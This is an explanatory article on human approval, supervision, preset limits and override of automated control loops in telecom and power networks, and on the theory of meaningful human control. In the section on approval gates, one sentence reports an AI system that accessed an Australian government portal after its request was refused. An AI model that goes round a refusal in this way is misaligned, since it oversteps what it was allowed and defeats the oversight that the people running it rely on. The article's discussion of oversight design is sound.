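# Human override and meaningful human control over autonomous network operations

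## How networks control themselves and where a person can intervene

In a human override, a person stops, reverses or replaces what an automated system is doing. Meaningful human control is a broader standard that campaigners and philosophers first developed for weapons. It requires that a system respond to human reasons, and that its actions trace back to someone able to understand and answer for them. Both ideas are now relevant to telecom, cloud, power and rail networks, where software increasingly detects faults, chooses remedies and applies them without waiting for human approval.

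The firm or public body that runs such a network, here called the network company, monitors it from a control room. The staff on duty are called operators, although telecom documents often use that word for the company itself. Power-grid operators deal with problems such as overloaded lines by combining their own expertise with live data, forecasts and simulations. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that these operators still search for remedies largely by hand. Railway operators reschedule and reroute trains after a delay or an infrastructure failure, with some help from traffic management software. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) recount in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that telecom staff spent decades monitoring equipment, analysing incidents and changing settings through predefined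 procedures. This approach worked while networks changed slowly.

### One fault, followed twice

Suppose a mobile base station on the edge of a town stops transmitting because its radio unit has failed. In a control room without automation, an alarm appears on a screen among several others, and an operator works out which of them share a cause. She checks that the site still has power and a data link, then restarts the radio unit remotely, but the alarm returns. A crew has to drive out with a new unit. Until then, a suburb has poor coverage or none. The operator can improve coverage there by raising the transmit power of two neighbouring stations and tilting their antennas so that their signal reaches further into the gap. She then watches whether calls in the suburb begin to connect, and restores the old settings once the crew has finished.

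A control loop is software that repeatedly measures the network, analyses the measurements, decides, acts and measures the result. Engineers often call this sequence MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over a shared store of knowledge. Belter and Głąbowski trace the model to research on autonomic computing, which aimed to build computer systems that configure and repair themselves. 3GPP (2023), the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, lists the same steps, except that it uses "decide" instead of "plan".

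ETSI (2021), the European telecommunications standards institute, describes each stage in enough detail to apply it to the failed base station. Monitoring collects alarms and traffic counts and puts them into a common format. Analysis determines what happened and why, in this case that a radio unit has failed and the drop in traffic is not just low demand. Planning selects the remedy, which is more power and a new antenna tilt at two neighbouring stations, and execution translates it into commands for particular equipment. ETSI notes that the equipment receiving the commands need not be the equipment that supplied the data. Here the commands must go to the neighbouring stations because the failed one cannot restore its own coverage.

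A 3GPP workflow in iTecSpec's *Generic workflow* divides the middle of the loop into successive tasks, which are classifying the problem (weak coverage, high load, low throughput), locating its cause, generating possible adjustments, evaluating them and choosing which to execute. iTecSpec's *Concepts and background* explains that a person may do any one of these tasks, or software may do it with or without human help. How the tasks are divided helps determine the network's autonomy level, a grade from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). An operator who chooses among three remedies generated by software and one who diagnoses the fault herself are both in the loop, but they do very different jobs, so it isn't enough to ask whether there is a human in the loop.

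The control loop continues after the commands are sent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision software in network control, distinguishes the acknowledgement of a command from a later change in measured performance, and holds that only a check on the outcome verifies the service. For example, a neighbouring station can confirm its new power setting while people behind a hill still have no signal. Automation shortens the outage, but the repair takes as long as before because software cannot replace the radio unit.

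### How fast the loops run

Speed largely settles which steps a person can join. 3GPP calls a loop open when a person intervenes in one or more of its steps, and adds that its completion time then depends on that person's availability and reaction time. In a closed loop nobody takes part in the steps; people provide control from outside, for instance by setting the goal. (Usage varies. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, reserve "open-loop" for automation that executes a predefined action without correcting itself by feedback, whether or not a person is present.)

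Radio networks offer the clearest figures, because the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that designs radio networks with open interfaces, sorts its control applications by speed. *Profiling and Scheduling Complex O-RAN Applications Across the 5G Edge and Cloud* (2026) gives the ranges as one second or more, 10 milliseconds to one second, and under 10 milliseconds. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) describes how applications in the slowest range can use historical measurements from many cells to update a policy. Those in the middle range use recent measurements from cells and phones to manage radio resources. Those in the fastest range have to run inside the radio equipment, next to the data. The equipment's built-in control already runs there, but the method for adding other applications is still a proposal outside the standardised design. Researchers have demonstrated beam and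 scheduling control at that speed on a testbed.

Only part of each interval is available for deciding, because collecting the data, sending it and executing the decision have to fit into the same interval. *SoK* makes this point about software, and it applies with more force to people. A loop that repeats every 10 milliseconds completes 360,000 cycles in an hour. Even a loop that repeats once per second completes 3,600, and no operator could approve them one by one. Orchestration, the placing of services on computers across the network, takes minutes or hours according to Belter and Głąbowski, so a person can read a proposal before it takes effect.

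Power networks and the internet show a similar range of speeds. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when local measurements indicate a short circuit. It must act before the current damages equipment, so engineers choose its thresholds beforehand and operators learn of the trip afterwards. Routing protocols automatically move internet traffic away from a broken link, usually before anyone has diagnosed the break. Balancing electricity supply against demand combines automatic correction with instructions from the control room, and is slower than relay protection because power stations need time to change their output. Human dispatch is the slowest, because the crew in the example has to be found, briefed and driven to the site. One incident can pass through control loops at several of these speeds, and people can make decisions only in the slower ones.

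### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Closed loops are meant to reduce direct human intervention, but ETSI considers it important that operators can still interact with any autonomous system, for example by specifying and changing its goals, monitoring its performance, and approving or rejecting its actions. Zhang and colleagues make a similar division based on how a system's output is used. They use the term "control delegation" for whether the output is only advisory, requires human approval, or takes effect automatically within an authorised scope.

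The difference is clearer if, in the base-station example, a maintenance crew is working close to the antennas on one of the two neighbouring masts, where higher transmit power could expose them to a harmful radio field. Their work permit is in a separate system that the control loop does not read.

Approval means that the automation proposes an action and waits until a person accepts it. The loop shows the operator its plan to raise power at both masts. If she knows about the crew or checks the permits, she refuses the plan or removes one mast from it. The suburb stays without coverage while she checks.

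Under supervision, the automation acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. It raises power at both masts within moments, and coverage returns. The operator has to notice that people are on one of the masts, and by the time she does, they have already had some exposure to the increased power.

Preset limits are bounds that people set in advance and software enforces while the automation runs. For example, an engineer may decide months ahead that no loop may raise power at a site with an open work permit. The loop then leaves power at that site alone, whoever is on duty, but only if someone has thought of the rule and connected the permit system to supply the data. 3GPP (2025) lists an attribute for disallowed actions, which restricts what a loop may execute. It also describes goals with parameter boundaries, and requires that a person or another management system be told when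 a loop can no longer adjust within them. In a related technique, runtime assurance, a simpler safety controller takes over when a more advanced one approaches unsafe behaviour.

A network company can combine all of these. It might let software restart equipment freely, change transmit power within limits while an operator watches, and shut down a whole site only after approval. As automation grows, operators stop controlling the settings directly and instead control the closed loops that change them. A draft specification in 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on Rapporteur cleanup and corrections* (2025) describes closed loops as "taking control away from operators", and then explains how operators are to direct the loops' characteristics and behaviour.

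### Veto, pause, reversal, takeover and shutdown

Stepping in can mean several different acts, and software that supports one of them may not support the others.

A veto rejects an action before it happens, as when the operator in the example refuses the power increase at the occupied mast. The chance to veto is built into approval, but under supervision a person can veto an action only if the loop stops between deciding and executing it. ETSI has defined pause points for this purpose, where a loop halts and notifies whoever is responsible.

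A pause holds the loop where it is without rejecting anything. An operator might pause it for two minutes to telephone the crew. ETSI (2022) presented a list of loop controls at a workshop. In that list, enabling pause points, announcing that a loop has reached one, and continuing afterwards are mandatory, but the command to pause a loop directly is optional. Pause points are chosen beforehand, so an operator who sees trouble at an unplanned moment needs the optional command.

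Reversal restores the settings that the automation changed. It requires a record of the earlier settings and knowledge of how far the effects spread. ETSI requires loops to log their actions, and the company should be able to configure how long the logs are kept. In an example from the 3GPP draft, a loop acts on one cell and is expected to affect four, but two others are also affected. An operator who checks only the expected four will miss part of the damage. Reversal cannot reconnect dropped calls or undo the crew's exposure.

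In a manual takeover, a person makes the decisions instead of the loop. 3GPP provides for this by letting a closed loop become an open one, in which people make the decisions. The operator could then lower the power at the occupied mast, raise it further at the other, and move a temporary station into the suburb. She also becomes responsible for the whole problem, including whatever the loop had been compensating for when she took over.

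3GPP describes shutdown, or deactivation, as stopping the loop from running. This does not by itself undo the loop's changes, so unless the designers have added a return to earlier settings, the occupied mast keeps transmitting at high power with no loop to correct it. Other loops keep running. Belter and Głąbowski describe an energy controller that reduces active resources while a second controller adds them to keep delays short. If the operator shuts down the loop that was maintaining coverage, an energy-saving loop might still put a neighbouring station to sleep for the night.

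### Where meaningful human control comes from

These overrides let a person affect a machine. The argument over whether that amounts to control is older, and it began with weapons. An early statement of it is *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The UK government had promised Parliament that weapon systems would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and said this could be lawful. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little without a definition of human control. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so if that counts as human control, every weapon has it. The group called setting parameters alone "clearly not sufficient".

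It asked for three things in each individual attack. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a person must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The word "individual" was important because the group thought control would lose its meaning once a weapon made several attacks that each needed their own timely consideration. The phrase "meaningful human control" then spread without that qualifier. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that people used it for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over single attacks, and urged them to specify which they meant. The phrase is similarly ambiguous for networks, where control over each change of transmit power, over the loop that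 makes the changes, and over the network as a whole are separate demands. A network company can meet one while failing another.

The group's requirements resemble approval and would rule out most fast loops if applied to networks unchanged. But changing a power setting is different from launching an air strike, and the version of the idea that has spread most successfully beyond weapons is less strict about timing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an act when the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was the person's own. A person acting under a phobia may fail the first test, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as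 part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first is tracking, which requires that the system demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if circumstances were different, so good results so far are not enough. Their example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly but was actually detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The base-station loop has the same weakness. It does what the operators would want on evenings when the masts are empty, but it would behave the same way if a crew were on one of them, even though the crew's presence changes the relevant reasons.

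The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also appreciate that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They all mean well, but none of them meets both requirements. A software supplier's engineers and a network company's control-room staff could easily be in the same position. The company cannot fix this just by naming a responsible person. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that this person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically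 feasible to act on the responsibility.

Neither condition requires anybody to be present when the system acts. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of designers or legislators, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance in time and space. An engineer who wrote the work-permit rule, understood the loop and expected to answer for it could contribute more control than an operator watching the screen. Meaningful human control therefore does not automatically favour approval over preset limits. Kozlovski objects that reasons do not always favour a single action. Suppose that extra power at the unoccupied mast would restore the suburb but slow service in the town centre. If the reasons do not settle which is better, it is unclear what a loop that tracked them perfectly would do. A system can also satisfy both conditions and serve bad ends, since they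 are only tests of control.

A stop button alone meets neither condition. It gives a person a causal connection to the loop, but *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends less on such a connection than on how far the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. Until someone presses the button, the loop treats an occupied mast exactly like an empty one. Once someone presses it, the loop also stops helping the suburb, although the reasons were against acting on one mast and in favour of acting on the other. The button also fails the tracing condition, because having one doesn't help the user understand what the loop can do or is about to do. This problem came up early in the weapons debate. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics thought merely requiring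 an operator in the chain of decisions was too loose, given limited knowledge, short decision times and the biases that a display can induce. A well-informed operator with a button does make the whole arrangement responsive to reasons, but that responsiveness depends mostly on her knowledge of the crew, her understanding of the loop and the time she has to act.

People who accept all this still disagree about what role the person should have. Some want operators to approve important changes before they happen. Others would let the automation act while operators supervise and step in when needed. A third group prefers to set limits in advance and have software enforce them. A fourth, drawing on decades of research into human performance, argues that people supervise reliable automation badly. That argument most directly weakens the case for supervision, but it also weakens the case for approval.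 Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether control-room staff notice the automation's errors, whether they have time to act, whether the override still works while the network is failing, and whether the person in charge has the authority to use it.

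## The case for human approval of important changes

Defenders of human approval want a person to accept a change before the automation carries it out if the change is hard to reverse or could harm many people at once. Few of them want operators to approve everything a control loop does.

Some changes have irreversible effects. If software energises a power line while a crew is working on it, restoring the earlier setting does not help the crew. Other changes are reversible in principle but remove the means of reversing them, as when a new configuration cuts a router off from the staff who would have to correct it. Changes also differ in how many people they affect. A badly chosen antenna tilt spoils reception in a few streets, but a bad routing policy can disconnect a country's subscribers, including people trying to call an ambulance. Overriding the policy afterwards can only shorten the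 outage, so supporters of human approval accept some delay to have a person check important changes first.

They also want somebody to answer for the result. In Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026), Sven Giesselbach of the group's IT subsidiary T-Systems argues that a company cannot delegate responsibility to an AI agent, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks by itself. The company using the agent has to decide which tasks to automate and what controls they need. *Building trust in the Age of AI*, from the mobile industry's trade body GSMA, reports that participants at a GSMA forum in Oslo agreed that this responsibility stays inside the company even when a supplier provides the technology. A company can answer for changes that no employee saw in advance, so this responsibility does not strictly require human approval. But approval helps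 to meet any legal duty of oversight, and it means that a particular person considered a particular action. That person satisfies the tracing condition only if they understood what they were accepting.

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a point in the software where a change waits for a person's decision. Suppose two routers connect a city's mobile network to the rest of the country. One starts losing data, so the automation prepares to move all the traffic to the other router and restart the faulty one. If the other router cannot carry the load, the whole city loses service.

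The software first has to turn its conclusion into a proposal that lists the exact commands, the equipment that will receive them, the expected effect and how to undo the change if it fails. "Fix data loss in the city" would be too vague to approve, because the software could try to fix it in several ways with very different risks.

In this case, the reviewer needs evidence along with the proposal: the error counts that point to a fault, the current load on the second router, a forecast for the next hour, and the alternatives that the software rejected. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network*, Tom Foottit of the equipment maker Cisco describes a similar design, in which software suggests a remedy with a confidence score and a person validates it. Foottit considers collecting measurements a largely solved problem and finds it harder to establish how the data relate to one another. An error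 count is of little use to a reviewer who cannot see which customers depend on the router. Deutsche Telekom (2026) has several agents jointly test explanations of a fault to reduce false positives. This should catch some careless diagnoses, but agents that all read the same faulty measurement may agree on the wrong cause. At least one piece of evidence should therefore come from another source, such as a technician at the site.

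The proposal's risk class then determines who reviews it. The operator on duty might approve a restart at a single mast, while a change to the city's routers might need approval from an engineer who knows the routing. The most serious changes might need approval from two people. Reviewers should be able to refuse the proposal or accept only part of it.

The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody replies. A proposal can expire, pass to a second reviewer, or take effect when the time-out ends. Letting a proposal take effect this way turns approval into supervision, because the change goes ahead unless someone stops it. If the proposal expires, the faulty router keeps losing data. A company might choose a smaller fallback, such as moving a third of the traffic while the software looks for another reviewer.

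Once the reviewer accepts, the software should check that the facts behind the proposal still hold, as the load on the second router may have risen while she was reading. A refusal must also stop the action. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was refused. A network company can make it harder to bypass a refusal by keeping the credentials for critical commands inside the gate, so that the automation cannot send those commands without approval. The last step is to check the outcome after execution, and Cisco likewise ends its sequence by verifying that service has recovered for users.

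The last step is to record what the software proposed, what the reviewer saw, who decided, when and why, and what happened next. Pearce asks how much autonomy a company can safely give an agent if it cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. Many companies lack such proof. Newman reports in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* that the industry association TM Forum and IBM surveyed AI decision-makers at 130 network companies. Of these, 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% of all the companies could produce evidence that an outsider could review. The survey covered AI in general, and approval gates would supply such evidence only for the changes that pass through them.

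### Sorting changes by risk

Joe Vaccaro, who runs Cisco's network platform, told TFiR in an interview that software may automatically repair a simple VLAN mismatch, in which two connected devices have different settings for a virtual subdivision of a network. For a complex or high-risk problem, he said, the software should stop after the diagnosis and hand the evidence to an engineer. Cisco lets customers set how much authority an agent has for each type of event.

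The risk of a change depends on how much damage a failure would do as well as how likely it is. One change might have a 1 in 100 chance of cutting off 50 customers for ten minutes, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting off a million customers for three hours. Multiplying chance, customers and minutes gives an expected loss of 5 customer-minutes for the first change and 18,000 for the second. Software could correctly report 99.99% confidence in the second change, even though it is the one that most needs a reviewer. A confidence score therefore cannot replace an estimate of how many people a failure would affect and how quickly staff could undo it.

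Sorting changes by risk can also fail if it relies on the same incomplete data as the proposal. In the base-station example, those data include no work permits, so the software would rate the power increase at the occupied mast as routine and no reviewer would see it. Small changes can also add up. Putting one station to sleep for the night is harmless, but two hundred separate decisions to do so could leave a region without coverage, even though the software would rate each one as low risk. Risk ratings therefore have to account for what the automation has already done and use information that the automation lacks.

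### What network companies do in 2026

*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, October 2026) reports that the German network company Deutsche Telekom wants increasingly autonomous networks but is keeping human approval for critical changes. The company recommends a similar division to businesses that buy its AI agents. It sells them a platform that grades agents' actions by risk and determines when a person must intervene, and customers can require approval every time for particularly critical actions. Giesselbach says the aim is to "apply the right level of control to each action".

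Most actions in Deutsche Telekom's own network go ahead without approval. The company's systems resolved roughly 70% of network incidents automatically in 2024, and its target is 90%, according to de Looper (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production*. Ahmed Hafez, who leads its network strategy, said at a 2025 forum covered in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* that agents make most decisions themselves and a human team reviews what they do. The agents choose from a finite list of actions that the company considers safe and log each action and its result, and staff can stop them at any point. The company therefore uses approval as one layer of control but relies mostly on supervision and preset limits.

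The company's RAN Guardian Agent, which monitors the radio network around large public events, is a good example of what it exempts from human approval. Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February 2026 carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. Speed is a better explanation than workload for why the company lets the agent act alone, since an operator could easily have read five proposals. Geelen says managing a major event now takes around a minute, down from hours, and even a prompt reviewer would add several minutes. The stakes are also fairly low, because the agent reallocates capacity or adjusts settings at a few sites.

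Geelen's earlier account of the launch describes separate agents for recommending a measure and for executing and documenting it. A company with that design could require human approval between the two steps for riskier changes and let the rest proceed automatically. Whether to do so will become a more pressing question with MINDR, a successor that extends the approach to the core of the network, where a mistake can affect far more people than one near a carnival parade. MINDR's first production releases are planned for later in 2026.

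There is less evidence about other companies, and much of it comes from suppliers. Foottit told RCR Wireless News that "most of our customers want to see that open loop", meaning a recommendation they can validate before implementing it. Techzine's *A deep-dive into Cisco's AgenticOps approach to network operations* describes agents that can present their plans for approval before execution. Cisco sells these tools, but its account of cautious customers fits a survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value and TM Forum, in which the average autonomy level was 1.9. Emilie Sirvent-Hien of Orange told the GSMA forum that AI agents were both the biggest opportunity and the biggest risk at the moment.

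Several of these companies regard human approval as a temporary stage in automation. Ericsson says network companies need confidence in the algorithms before people can step out of the loop, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos want autonomous networks, but Ericsson says trust remains key hurdle*. Rakuten Symphony's *How AI earns trust in autonomous operations* (2025) describes how the Japanese network company Rakuten Mobile introduced automation in deliberate steps, a process it calls "letting the machine convince you".

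A track record is better evidence for common changes than for rare ones. If software has made 300 independent changes of one type without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Routine adjustments might reach 300 in a week. A major change that happens twice a year would take 150 years, and the network and the software would both change greatly in that time. A good record on antenna settings is also little evidence of how the software would handle the city's routers. There is therefore a reasonable case for keeping human approval for rare, severe changes after removing it elsewhere.

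### How many proposals one person can review

Suppose the automation in one control room produces 600 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and a single operator has to approve them all. She has 48 seconds for each proposal if she takes no breaks and does nothing else, or 24 if other duties fill half the shift. In that time she could read a summary of the router proposal, but she could hardly check the forecast or call a technician.

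If the company sends her only the riskiest 5%, she receives 30 proposals and has 16 minutes for each, or eight if other duties fill half her shift. The remaining 570 take effect without her. Whether this makes the network safer depends on how well the company identifies the risky proposals. Suppose ten of the 600 would cause serious harm, and an operator with 48 seconds per proposal would stop four of them. With 16 minutes per proposal, she stops three-quarters of the harmful ones she receives. If she receives eight of the ten, she stops six, which is two more than if she had hurriedly reviewed everything. If she receives only four, she stops three, which is one fewer than in the hurried review. These catch rates are invented, but a company could estimate its own by having engineers examine a random sample of the changes that took effect without human approval.

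### Delay and unread approvals

Critics object first to the delay, which includes the time a proposal spends waiting for the operator to finish earlier ones. If the 30 proposals arrive at random times and each takes ten minutes to review, she is busy for only 300 of the shift's 480 minutes. Queueing theory still gives an average wait of about eight minutes before she starts on a new proposal, so a decision takes about 18 minutes in all. Real faults make this worse because they arrive together. For example, a storm that damages twenty sites produces its proposals within the same hour. If the operator instead reviewed all 600 proposals at 45 seconds each, the average wait would still be more than five minutes, even for trivial changes.

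Cisco therefore expects people to stop approving every action in real time and instead design policies, supervise outcomes and intervene at "higher-value decision points". Defenders of approval could accept this if those points include approval before the most dangerous changes. They can also reduce the harm from waiting by separating the urgent part of a remedy from the irreversible part. In the router example, the automation could immediately move some traffic, within the second router's spare capacity, and request approval only before the restart. This does not work when there is no harmless temporary measure, or when the damage is complete before anyone could read a proposal.

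The other main objection is that people approve proposals without reading them, especially when nearly every proposal is sound. This approval fatigue would mean that approval delays changes without providing a real check. Supporters of human approval would require it for only a few changes, so that each request is unusual enough to deserve attention, and would give reviewers evidence they can test. Reviewers would then have more time for each request, but they might not use it. If nobody has refused a proposal for a year, the automation may have made no serious errors, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. The company can test whether reviewers are still looking by occasionally submitting a proposal it knows to be wrong, with execution disabled, and seeing whether anyone refuses it.

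## The case for supervising automation and stepping in

Human approval suits changes that are rare and severe, but most network changes are neither. When Winter Storm Fern cut power to more than a million customers in the United States in January 2026, T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. At one minute each, operators would have needed 500 hours to approve them. Mobile customers would have waited without a signal for adjustments that operators would almost always have accepted.

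Supporters of supervision argue that software should do the routine work while people watch the results and deal with exceptions. One reason is that most routine mistakes are reversible. If software tilts an antenna badly, somebody can tilt it back a few minutes later, so an occasional mistake may do less harm than making every customer wait. Supporters also point out that people have information the software lacks. An operator may hear that a hospital is moving patients to a sports hall with poor coverage. Probably nobody has written a rule for that, and the software has no data about it until calls start to fail, but the operator can step in and shift capacity there.

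Some network companies also see the ability to step in as a public duty. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) reports that Cathal Kennedy, acting technology chief of the Norwegian company Telenor, argued that telecom networks are so critical that people need to be able to "not just oversee, but change whenever we want". Kennedy's ideal is still a network that runs like an automated car factory with 20 employees. Twenty people could not approve every change to a national network, so the software would have to act first, with people keeping the power to intervene.

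### Exceptions that software hands over and errors it misses

Software can hand a case to a person when the problem matches no known fault, when its confidence is low, when every remedy would break a preset limit, or when a remedy has failed. In the base-station example, the loop raises power at two neighbouring stations, but calls in the suburb still fail. It then stops, alerts the operator and shows her what it tried and measured. She sees that a hill blocks the signal and sends a temporary station. For this one case, the software waits for her decision, much as it would under approval.

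Other errors produce no alert because the software counts them as successes. For example, when the loop raises power at the occupied mast, calls recover and all the measurements it reads improve. "Handling exceptions" therefore means both answering alerts and noticing mistakes that raise none. Experiments on missed errors suggest that a control room can be good at answering alerts and still miss mistakes that don't trigger them.

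Better displays may help. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes a "hypervision tool" built by AI4REALNET, a European Union project on power grids, railways and air traffic. The tool shows operators each of the AI's recommendations alongside its context and measures of its robustness. But a display that draws only on the data the loop already reads would not show the crew on the mast.

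### What people still do at each autonomy level

Two closely related telecom scales, one in 3GPP's specification TS 28.100 and the other from TM Forum, grade how much of this work software has taken over. Both divide network operations into five kinds of task. Four match the steps of a control loop: awareness (monitoring), analysis, decision and execution. The fifth, intent handling, means translating a goal, such as keeping emergency calls connected during a storm, into rules for the control loops and checking whether the loops have met it.

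3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* and TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divide these tasks between people and software in the same way:

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | Software | Both | Both | People | People |
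| 3 | Software | Software | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Both |
| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level* applies the scale to fault repair. At level 1, software collects some of the relevant data, filters alarms and carries out remedies that people have specified. At level 2, it also recognises faults and narrows down their location, but people still choose the remedy.

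At level 3, software also looks for the root cause, and for certain faults it can predict the failure and choose the remedy. It might handle a broken radio unit from start to finish but leave the operator to decide what to do after a flood damages the whole site. People still set the goals and judge whether the network has met them. 3GPP does not specify how people and software should share a task, so one level 3 network might require approval for every remedy, and another might let software act while an operator watches.

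At level 4, software predicts and diagnoses faults, then chooses and applies remedies without human intervention. An engineer might decide that emergency calls take priority over video, and the software would work out what each loop should do. TM Forum's level 4 target for fault management still requires people to review certain faults that software could repair remotely, and technicians visit sites to replace hardware. The target also calls for software to process at least 90% of "sub-scenarios" automatically. These are kinds of fault, not individual incidents, so the remaining 10% could be rare and still include the worst outages.

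At level 5, software does everything, without rules that people have defined beforehand. 3GPP makes human supervision of the software's repairs optional. It also gives human-reviewed decisions the highest authority when they conflict with the software's, at every level including level 5. But a level 5 network would comply even if nobody were watching it.

### Single scenarios and whole networks in 2026

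A company that announces level 4 has usually reached it for one scenario, which TM Forum defines as one type of operation in one part of the network. Telecoms Tech News (2026) reports that NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned a level 4 validation with the equipment maker Ericsson in June for managing atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. The software predicts the degradation, finds its cause and applies a fix, which it can reverse automatically. Ericsson's claim that this happens without human intervention covers only the "standard operational flow", so Telecoms Tech News recommends asking what falls outside that flow, how often this happens and who is on duty at those times.

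More validations followed in November. TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reports that the Malaysian network company DNB and Ericsson received one for managing radio network faults. TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reports more than 35 validations at a single TM Forum event. TelecomLead's *Telefonica advances AI-powered networks with 12 Level 4 autonomous network use cases* reports that the Spanish company Telefónica has 12 level 4 use cases in operation. Those 12 use cases do not make the whole network level 4, because faults and changes elsewhere may still need people at every step.

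Estimates for whole networks are much lower, and they vary. TM Forum's March 2026 report, which Fierce Network covered, puts most companies between levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* puts most companies at level 1 or 2 across all parts of the network. In an Accenture survey cited in Fierce Network's *Accenture*, 79% were at level 0 or 1. Much of this is self-assessment, and TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective. An executive at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, told Fierce Network that one very large North American company privately put itself between levels 1 and 2, although companies generally claim levels between 3 and 4 in public.

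Bain's breakdown of self-assessments by 45 companies is more useful than any overall figure because the scores differ so much by task. The average was 3.9 for saving energy, 2.7 for managing faults and only 1.9 for changing network equipment and configurations. A control room may therefore supervise software that puts stations to sleep at night while its staff make most configuration changes themselves. Bain attributes the low score for configuration mainly to old and fragmented systems, although the risk of a bad configuration spreading widely would also be a reason for caution.

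### Whether any company has removed the reviewer

None of 50 telecom companies had "removed a human from the loop", according to TeckNexus' *AI Agents in Telecom*. This research firm rated AI agents by how independently they work, using only claims that it could corroborate. At 54% of the companies, a person still executes every action an agent recommends. At another 42%, agents complete routine work and people step in for exceptions, and one company goes further. (With 50 companies, those figures make 27, 21 and one, which leaves one company unaccounted for.)

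The claim that companies still keep a reviewer for exceptions concerns fewer than half of the 50, because where people execute every action, there is no separate exception-handling job for the company to remove. Many of the agents handle customer service rather than network control. Two examples that TeckNexus itself describes also don't fit easily with a claim that every company keeps a person in the loop. The company e& has run a fully autonomous shop without staff since 2023, and a voice agent at Virgin Media O2 keeps scammers talking without a person ever picking up.

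The claim holds up better for network operations, where TeckNexus found no fully autonomous agent. Telecoms Tech News argues that level 4 calls for a human to review exceptions, so keeping a reviewer is not a shortfall. TM Forum's requirement of manual review for certain faults supports this. But TeckNexus's finding covers only documented AI agents, and older automation, such as protective relays and routing protocols, has long acted without a reviewer. A study based on public evidence might also miss a company that quietly stopped staffing the reviewer role.

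TeckNexus did not measure how many errors the reviewers catch. *Level 4 Autonomous Networks Are Coming*, a later TeckNexus article on a report by the mobile industry alliance NGMN, describes a "genuinely common failure mode" in which a company introduces automation faster than it trains and resources the team that supervises it. Such a company would still count as having a human in the loop.

### When overrides do more good than harm

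An operator who can override automation can also stop an action that is working correctly. For example, if the system raises a mast's power to restore coverage to a suburb, the operator may mistake the increase for a fault and reverse it, cutting off coverage again. Supervision is worthwhile only if overrides prevent more harm than they cause.

Let p be the share of the automation's actions that are wrong, and d the share of those errors that operators catch. Each caught error avoids harm H. Of the correct actions, which make up the remaining 1 − p, operators wrongly override a share f, at a cost of C each time. Over N actions, they prevent harm of N·p·d·H and cause harm of N·(1 − p)·f·C. N appears on both sides and cancels out, so supervision helps when

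p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·C

H includes only the harm that an override still prevents, so an override that comes too late adds nothing to H. The condition also leaves out the operators' wages.

In an illustrative example, an automated system takes 10,000 actions and gets 0.1% of them wrong. Operators catch 60% of the errors but also wrongly override 0.5% of the correct actions. They therefore catch 6 of the 10 errors and override about 50 of the 9,990 correct actions. Since 50 divided by 6 is about 8.3, supervision helps only if the average error does more than about 8.3 times as much harm as a wrong override.

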